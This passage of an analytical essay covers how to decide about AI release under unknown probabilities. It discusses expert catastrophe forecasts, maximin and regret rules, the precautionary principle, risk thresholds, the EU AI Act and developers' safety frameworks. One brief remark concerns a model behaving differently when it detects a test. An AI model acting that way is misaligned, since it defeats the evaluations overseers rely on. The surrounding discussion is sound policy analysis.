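4. *Follow each possibility until people settle into new habits.* If residents prefer the chatbot, visits become rare, and by 2045 people think it selfish of a parent to expect them. If residents still miss their families, leaving a parent with a chatbot comes to count as neglect.

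The choice of driver has political consequences. *Obesity in 2020*, a worked example of such scenarios, asks whether genetics research will lead only to more prevention or also to a pill that cures obesity. The answer strongly influences which of three competing ways of talking about obesity becomes dominant. *Obesity in 2020* also warns that calling a development a trend rather than a driver tends to place it beyond political influence. A company that treats chatbots in care homes as inevitable leaves out the possibility that people will refuse them.

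*Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) proposes that writers keep to realistic scenarios. A scenario must be consistent with what we know and have something in its favour, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The care home scenario meets this standard fairly well. Mobile phones changed how available people expect each other to be, and the duty to visit could change in a similar way. Moral rules have also lost their force before. In early twentieth-century England, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter, and hardly anyone there does now.

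Hopster also recommends that scenarios meant to guide decisions focus on possible harms, as climate scientists increasingly do when they can't assign reliable probabilities. Focusing on harms is sensible when time is short, but someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and they will probably judge by present values. The writer might list the end of the duty to visit as a loss, while people in 2045 see it as a relief for both generations. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking people of different ages and backgrounds to judge each ending and recording why they disagree.

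Detailed scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, because each added detail may make them more convincing. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance of coming true (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168).

Scenarios are more useful for deciding what to measure and what to keep easy to change. The company could count family visits before and after a care home introduces its chatbot, ask residents whether they miss their relatives, and make sure the home keeps enough staff to manage if it removes the chatbot. But the company can't learn from the scenarios how likely families are to stop visiting, so it can't include the lost visits in an expected-value calculation.

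## How should we decide when the probabilities are unknown?

An expected-value calculation needs probabilities. When nobody can calculate them, researchers often ask well-informed people to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, does this with a panel of several hundred AI experts from industry, universities and government. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about major risks. It also asked superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and members of the public.

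One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public put it at 35%. (The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below.)

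Another question was about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert sees a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans by then, the figures are 5% and 10%. So anyone who wants a single figure also has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who accepted the median figures and thought rapid progress 25% likely would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and one who thought it 75% likely would put it at 8%.

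Medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the same panel, finds that disagreement among its 339 experts is about as large as the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. Famous individuals tend to give high figures. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to today's AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

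Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, found that they considered each of 24 listed risks more than 5% likely to turn catastrophic, even if people took practical steps to prevent it. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), "catastrophe" meant either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. It is also unclear how to combine the 24 figures. If each risk had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.95^24), but 5% if all 24 would result from the same event.

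People can also change their estimates quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges; the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, so its views weren't typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question.

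### Are the estimates good enough to act on?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate of extinction risk to a sceptic, and conclude that they all fail.

We can't work out a rate for human extinction through AI from past cases, because there are none. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but they can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. We have no theory that lets us make similar calculations about how people will develop and control AI.

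When the probabilities are unknown, we are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts still put it at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

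Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is very little reason to trust their estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet with a common method of scoring predictions, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster is better.

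Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a government that limits people's freedom by restricting AI development owes an explanation to those who lose by it, and that an expert's hunch doesn't provide one.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid judging how likely a danger is. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that people who call a risk "negligible" are already making a vague forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about probabilities when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A government that does nothing acts just as it would if it had estimated a low risk. This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that making a decision commits anyone to a particular figure. A decision may assume only that the probability is below some level.

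Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that a percentage needn't express much knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. "Ten per cent" is therefore just a clearer way to say "unlikely, but not very unlikely". This seems right, but a single number leaves out how much more we could learn. A few practice tosses would help us bet on the biased coin, while we would learn nothing from tossing the fair one. Axios observes that, inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Politicians who hear the number need to know that, because the uncertainty affects how much they could gain from further research.

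Governments also act on other dangers for which the estimates are poor. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, mentions two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed by a factor of ten. Hardly anyone concludes that governments should ignore nuclear war. The paper also describes how, in early March 2020, some people dismissed warnings of a COVID-19 pandemic because the warnings rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project argues that people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety. Examples of scares that came to nothing would only show that people shouldn't be certain of disaster either.

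Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI's progress on specific tests more, because forecasters can find out fairly soon whether they were right. But the record so far is not very reassuring. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had predicted.

Another problem with using such estimates in policy is that they usually include a guess about the policy. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% because she expects governments to impose strict rules. A government can't then cite her 3% as a reason not to impose them. Kestin and Soares partly avoided this by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but a decision-maker needs a separate estimate for each option.

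Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate of extinction risk is authoritative just because an expert gave it. But they also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. People who believe in a right not to be endangered would put the burden on the companies developing AI.

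### One decision, several rules

How much a missing probability matters depends on the options. Suppose the company can release its general-purpose model to everyone, release it in stages to a growing number of users, or hold it back. Suppose the model's effects on society will be either benign or severe. The table gives the value of each result and some figures for the rules explained below.

| Option | If effects are benign | If effects are severe | Worst result | Largest regret |
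| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | +60 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of severe effects, the expected value of release is 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, or 100 − 1,100p. For staged release it is 60 − 140p, and for holding back it is 0. Release is better than staged release if 100 − 1,100p > 60 − 140p, which is true when p is below 40/960, or about 4.2%. Staged release is better than holding back if p is below 60/140, or about 43%. An optimist who puts the chance at 6% and a pessimist who puts it at 35% should therefore both choose staged release, although their estimates differ by a factor of about six.

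The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. If severe effects after a full release were worth −1,000,000, release would be best only if their probability were below about 0.004%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If a loss is large enough, its estimated probability hardly matters, so whoever chose the size of the loss has effectively made the decision.

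Other rules don't use probabilities. *Maximin* means picking the option whose worst result is the least bad. The worst results here are −1,000, −80 and 0, so under this rule the company should hold the model back. The rule is simple and protects people from disaster, but the choice would be the same if severe effects had a one-in-a-billion chance, or if the benefits were a thousand times larger. The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suitable only in special circumstances: when there is good reason to distrust the probabilities, when the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and when the other options could have intolerable results. The company may well be right to distrust the probabilities. But if the benefits include treatments for sick people, it can't claim that people care very little about gaining them.

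*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. If effects are benign, the best result is +100, so the regret is 0 for release, 40 for staged release and 100 for holding back. If they are severe, the best result is 0, and the regrets are 1,000, 80 and 0. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, at 80. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss.

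Oddly, however, adding an option that the company won't choose can change which of the other options minimax regret recommends. Suppose the company could also withhold the model and spend money helping hospitals defend themselves against similar models from other companies. This is worth −50 if such models are harmless, because the money was wasted, and +30 if they are dangerous. The best result under severe effects is now +30, so the largest regret rises to 110 for staged release but stays at 100 for holding back. The new option's largest regret is 150. Under the rule, the company should now hold back and do nothing. Anyone who uses minimax regret could therefore influence the result by deciding which options to list.

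### What does "1% to 10%" settle?

The company's assessors will often know something about the probability but not enough to give a single figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes representing such a belief as a set of probabilities. The set is like a committee in which each member has a precise opinion and updates their own figure when new evidence arrives.

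Suppose the committee members' estimates of the probability of severe effects range from 1% to 10%. At 1%, full release is worth 89, staged release 58.6 and holding back 0. At 10%, the values are −10, 46 and 0. Every member prefers staged release to holding back, so the company can rule out holding back. But members whose estimates are below 4.2% prefer full release, while the others prefer staged release.

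A cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −10 for release, 46 for staged release and 0 for holding back, so this rule selects staged release. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which accepts any option that at least one member of the committee thinks is best. This allows both release and staged release and leaves the company to choose between them on other grounds. Bradley examined such rules in a thesis, applied them to climate decisions and reached mostly negative conclusions, because decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult". The range narrows the choice, but deciding how cautious to be within it is a value judgement.

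The encyclopedia entry also warns that a lowest and a highest probability don't fully describe a belief. One assessor may think the chance is 1% if a certain safeguard works and 10% if it fails. Another may have no idea where in that range the chance lies. Both would report "1% to 10%", but only the first knows to test the safeguard next.

Values can be imprecise too. Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* gives the example of a graduate who can't say exactly how likely she is to succeed at medical school or how much she would like being a doctor. If the company can only place the value of severe effects after a full release between −500 and −2,000, the probability below which release is best could be anywhere from 2.0% to 8.7%.

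### Outcomes missing from the table

All these rules consider only the two possibilities in the table's columns, and no one can add a column for an outcome that no one has thought of. A column labelled "something else" wouldn't help much, because the company couldn't say what release would be worth in that case.

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company that has never made such a list can't excuse itself by saying the misuse was unforeseeable.

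Assessors can also allow for the chance that their own calculation is wrong, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends. Suppose they calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in 1,000,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the estimate is then a guess, since no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. They are right, but leaving out that possibility would also be a guess, because it assumes the model can't be wrong.

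The opposite danger is that people take every imaginable disaster seriously. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses arguments that start only from the fact that something could happen. Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to fire a new pistol at his own head for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even without evidence that it is, because he loses nothing by putting it down. But almost any action could start a war through some chain of events, and we can't stop acting altogether. Hansson proposes two tests for such arguments.

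The first is to look for alternative effects, by asking whether the technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Hansson's example is research on tiny devices that carry a drug to the right organ. The devices could turn out to be toxic after many years of use, but they could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so the possibility of poisoning isn't enough to justify banning the research.

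The second is to look for alternative causes, by asking whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the technology. Critics worried that nanotechnology would create a divide between people who had it and people who didn't. Hansson answers that almost any useful invention would do this, including whatever researchers would work on instead. The claim that AI will first benefit rich countries fails the test for the same reason, unless the critic can point to something particular about AI, such as its ability to replace the cheap labour that poor countries sell.

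Terrorists could use an openly published model to make a virus. The same model could help scientists make vaccines, but it isn't obvious that this is equally plausible or that the vaccines would come in time. Terrorists might also be able to make the virus with models that are already public, in which case publishing one more adds little danger. The tests don't settle the matter, but they raise questions that biologists and AI testers can investigate.

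The tests do require a judgement that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another. Hansson denies that this brings probabilities back in, because the condition only stops people from appealing to mere possibilities when there is evidence that one is likelier. The tests also require a moral judgement about which effect matters more. Hansson mentions further signs that a possibility is serious: novel technology, effects with no limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. A powerful AI model that anyone can copy and that people use in banking, news and schools shows all three.

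### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for dangers that nobody has proved. Under its weak form, a lack of full proof is no excuse for failing to take sensible precautions against serious harm. Governments adopted a version of this for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. A government that applied the weak form to AI could require the company to test its model for dangerous capabilities before anyone had suffered from them. Under the strong form, nobody may start an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe, so the company would have to prove its model safe before releasing it.

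The weak form is easy to defend, because regulators who wait for proof will sometimes need evidence that ordinary studies can't provide. Hansson notes that research on human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. Common fatal diseases kill roughly one person in ten, so a product could kill one user in 100 through such a disease without researchers noticing. Yet people usually propose limits of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 for an acceptable risk of death. A danger can therefore be a thousand times larger than the limit and still leave no clear evidence.

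Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the most influential objection to the strong form in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions have risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every serious risk forbids the precautions as well. Suppose a medical model would save 2,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100,000 people. Another year of testing would certainly reveal any such fault. Releasing the model now might kill 100,000 people, so the strong principle forbids it. But 2,000 people will die if the release is delayed, so the principle seems to forbid that too. In expectation, the delay loses 2,000 lives and saves 1,000. If the chance of a fault were 5%, the delay would save 5,000 and be well worth it.

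A defender of the principle could say that it forbids only injuring people, not failing to help them. This helps with the company's choice but much less with the government's, because a regulator that bans the model actively keeps patients from something that would have saved them.

A better reply is that the company can still release the model after waiting a year, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them. The deaths during the delay are also irreversible, but releasing the model takes away the chance to make a different decision later. Sunstein accepts that irreversible and catastrophic harms deserve extra caution, so he mainly objects to a principle that covers the risks on only one side.

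Keeping a choice open is valuable if we learn something in the meantime. In the table's example, suppose a trial would raise an alarm for 80% of models with severe effects and, mistakenly, for 10% of benign ones. The company initially puts the probability of severe effects between 1% and 10%. If the trial raises no alarm, that range falls to between 0.2% and 2.4%, and every committee member favours release. If it raises an alarm, the range rises to between 7.5% and 47%, and no member favours release.

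With a single starting probability of 5%, the best option without a trial is staged release, worth 53. With the trial, the company can release the model if there is no alarm and use staged release if there is one, which is worth 78 on average. The trial is therefore worth having as long as the delay reduces this value by less than 25. This assumes that the company knows how accurate its trial is, which is doubtful for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

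The argument supports a delay only if someone learns something during it. A company that locks its model away for a year and runs no tests loses a year of benefits and learns nothing. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree on this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society fairly slowly and that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal. *Radical Optionality* takes seriously the possibility of a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. It argues that governments must build the capacity to oversee AI before they know its effects, because building it takes years.

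They agree less about restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution can be justified, but they think it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened, partly because it restricts companies that have hurt nobody. They also argue that keeping one model from the public gains little time, because openly published models are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather make society more resilient through measures that would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly safe, such as finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

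This is good advice for known dangers. They accept that checks before release can give defenders time, and a few months may be what a hospital needs to repair its software. The advice helps less with outcomes nobody has thought of, because nobody knows which defences to build.

### Releasing a technology as an experiment

If people can learn some of AI's effects only by using it, releasing a model is partly an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), van de Poel argues that we should say so openly and judge the release as an experiment. We often can't tell whether a new technology's risks are acceptable, because we don't know what they are, but we can still ask whether trying it out is acceptable, and under what conditions.

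Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions, based on the principles for medical research on human subjects. The experiment should be the only reasonable way to get the knowledge. The people in charge should scale up deliberately, monitor what happens, contain the risks, and be able and willing to stop. They should avoid becoming so dependent on the technology that they can't realistically stop. Harm should be reversible or compensated. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection. These conditions are less paralysing than the strong precautionary principle, because a company can meet them without first proving that its product is safe.

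A model that runs only on the company's own computers can meet several of them. The company can begin with 10,000 users and expand to a million if nothing goes wrong. It can check what users type for signs of misuse, although close monitoring conflicts with their privacy. It can also withdraw the model or restrict who uses it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two models that Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government can give such an order only while somebody still controls access to the model.

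Wide use makes these conditions harder to meet. Small trials can't reveal the effects of near-universal use, so the last steps in scaling up have to be large, and by then hospitals and firms may depend on the model. The company can reduce these problems by requiring important customers to keep a way of working without the model, and by delaying larger releases until someone has studied the smaller ones.

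Consent is the hardest condition to meet. Users can agree to take part and can leave, but a job applicant whose CV the model rejects had neither choice, and neither did someone whose savings a criminal steals with the model's help. Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with information and influence for those affected, rather than each person's consent, which would give everyone a veto. Few AI releases have had anything like this. Terms and conditions don't come close, since users learn very little about the experiment from them and other people learn nothing.

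An openly published model fails more of the conditions. Nobody can monitor what people do with it on their own computers or stop the experiment, and users can remove its safeguards. But publication also has advantages that are reasons to accept some risk. Outside researchers can examine the model, and a hospital can run it without depending on one company's good will.

The company could still take small steps before the irreversible one. It could run the model on its own computers for a year, let outsiders study the effects, and publish the weights only if the results were good. Even a developer that publishes without its own trial could learn from similar private models, which have usually been in use for some months by then. That only works if the companies running those models tell outsiders what went wrong, and if the developer will wait for the answer.

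## Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and by what right?

A company that releases its model in stages has to decide in advance which results would make it stop the release. If 3 of the first 10,000 users end up in hospital after following the model's advice, the company could withdraw the model, or it could fix the fault and carry on. One way to settle this beforehand is to set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which nobody may build, release or use a system. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much danger other people have to live with, so they need some right to make that decision.

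Even choosing what the threshold measures is a moral decision. Suppose two AI systems help to run power grids. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the second has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing one that kills 10. Each causes 0.1 expected deaths a year (1,000 ÷ 10,000 and 10 ÷ 100). Over a century, the second system has about a 63% chance of killing somebody, while the first has about a 1% chance.

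A regulator that limits expected deaths must treat the two systems alike. One that especially wants to avoid large disasters might require an accident with 100 times as many deaths to be 10,000 times less likely. If it allows a 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths, it then allows only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, and the first system fails. In effect, this regulator counts each death in the large accident as 100 times as bad as a death in the small one. Measuring the systems can't settle whether it should. A large accident can also destroy a community, but critics can answer that a widow's loss is no greater when 999 other people die on the same day, and that the same money might save more lives if spent on preventing small accidents.

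### How older industries set their limits

Governments have often set limits only after a disaster. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan give the example of the United States, which introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. They also compare nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and find much the same division of work in all four. A government agency weighs a technology's benefits against its dangers and defines the acceptable level of risk. Companies then have to show that their products meet it, and inspectors keep checking.

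The table gives some of the limits that Behrens and Özcan and Ziosi and colleagues report.

| Regulator | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear | Damaged reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| French nuclear | Damaged reactor core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| UK nuclear | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |

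A country with 100 reactors exactly at the American limit would have a damaged core about once a century on average, compared with about once every 1,000 years at the French limit. Neither limit is a scientific discovery. The French regulator demands more safety, which costs money, and electricity customers probably pay for it.

Besides using its two figures, the British regulator requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the extra safety is worth. Each operator submits a safety case, a structured argument in which it sets out the hazards and explains why further precautions would be disproportionate. The regulator then has to judge every plant individually.

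AI regulators could copy this division of work more easily than the figures. A limit on core damage is useful because engineers know roughly how often reactor parts fail and what happens after a core melts. Nobody knows as much about what happens after a model learns to write malicious software. That makes it hard for inspectors to check whether a company is within a limit, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose the limit.

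### What the EU AI Act counts as acceptable

The EU AI Act sets no such figures for high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the developer must reduce a system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this. It will usually be the developer, because most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, as Orwat and colleagues point out. National authorities can later order corrections or take a system off the market.

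Developers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The thresholds have to suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no numbers. One company might let its CV sorter wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, while a competitor might allow 15%.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only the risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. If software that sorts CVs became so common that personal contacts mattered more in hiring, no single developer could do much about it, so Article 9 probably wouldn't cover that effect. It therefore leaves out many of the societal effects that are hardest to foresee.

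EU legislators disagreed about how much developers should have to reduce risks. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring developers to reduce them "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, because a developer can always add one more precaution.

EU rules for medical devices already contained the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and the revised version ruled out "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported that it was unclear where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies still weighed safety against money, but the strict rule encouraged them to hide it.

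Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, which they take partly from negligence law. A court that applies this standard considers how likely and severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much less useful the precaution would have made the activity. They give the example of speed limits. A limit of 5 km/h would make everyone safer, but it would also make cars nearly useless. Cost can matter to the public too, because a medical AI system with every imaginable precaution might be too expensive for a poor hospital.

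Suppose a precaution would prevent €1 million of expected harm. On a plain cost-benefit test, the developer must take it only if it costs less than €1 million. Under a strict reading of "as far as possible", the developer must take it even if it costs €500 million. ALARP falls between the two, excusing the developer only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. A precaution costing €2 million would probably be compulsory, but one costing €500 million would not. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a compromise because it favours caution but still takes cost into account.

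The final law only partly follows their advice. Developers must now reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's draft. That draft also required developers to weigh precautions against the system's benefits and required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders taking part where relevant. Article 9 leaves all of this out, though it requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, which gives courts some room to consider proportionality. Still, many precautions are technically feasible but enormously expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the feasibility requirement would be practicable only alongside Parliament's other references to reasonableness, most of which the final law omits.

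Some organisations that use high-risk systems have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A welfare office that wanted to use AI to decide on benefits would have to describe:

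- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- who will supervise the system
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The office must send the results to the authority that supervises the market. This would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had never considered, for example, families with dual citizenship. But Article 27 doesn't specify how much harm is too much or require the office to consult those families. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV sorter doesn't have to do the assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more.

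The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce possible systemic risks across the EU. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

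The Code lets developers choose how much risk to accept, but it asks them to define their criteria and to give their reasons when they release a model. They can express risk in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues add that the criteria must include a safety margin, in case tests miss something, safeguards fail or the model improves after the assessment. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a certain disaster, but its past estimates have sometimes been five times too low. To allow for an error of that size, it should release the model only if its estimate is below 1 in 50,000.

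Much of this is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Rules | Start |
| --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Its preamble also states that the changes don't reduce the level of protection the law seeks, which may be true of the level people will eventually have. The delay is still a decision about acceptable risk, because a woman whom a CV sorter wrongly rejects in 2027 will lack protection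 that the original timetable would have given her.

### What the companies promise

Many of the largest AI developers have also written their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues evaluated them. (Six others that made the promise had not.)

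Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible for what. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

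The frameworks were especially weak on stating how much risk the company accepts, and no company scored above 22% on this. xAI's framework covers misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company specifies what probability of such an event it would accept. A risk threshold needs that probability as well as the size of the harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of thousands of deaths is a very different risk from a one-in-ten chance.

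Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input when deciding how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to research and to information shared in industry forums, neither of which is public input.

A company that sets its own limit can also move it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the cyberattack thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to judge their safeguards by what competitors do. If another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. This can be sensible for one company, but if all of them do it, the least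 careful company sets the standard for everybody.

Stelling and colleagues evaluated only the written frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. They checked whether each commitment was present but did not judge its quality. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about the public, because a company that had consulted people about how much risk they would accept would have had good reason to mention it.

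A California law, SB-53, makes such frameworks partly binding by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This helps if the framework contains firm promises. But a company that has only said it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate that statement, so the law may reward companies for writing vague frameworks.

### Why a good limit is hard to write

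Ziosi and colleagues list several unsolved problems with criteria for accepting risk. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. These thresholds measure what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who is trying to use it and how well other people can defend themselves. Capability thresholds are even less suitable for threats to fundamental rights, because a model can discriminate without having any dangerous capability. Rules could instead be based on the harm itself, as the British limit on deaths is, but then somebody has to estimate that harm.

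It is also unclear how to judge a model's total risk. Separate limits on each danger let the total grow, just as separate limits on each company do. Ten independent dangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, create about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one will occur. Some industries allow a new risk if the operator has reduced another risk by at least as much. This may be fair when both risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people. It's much less fair to let a lender discriminate against applicants because its new model has reduced fraud.

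Companies also apply their criteria so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them. One developer won't release a model that reaches a threshold, while another will add safeguards and carry on. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

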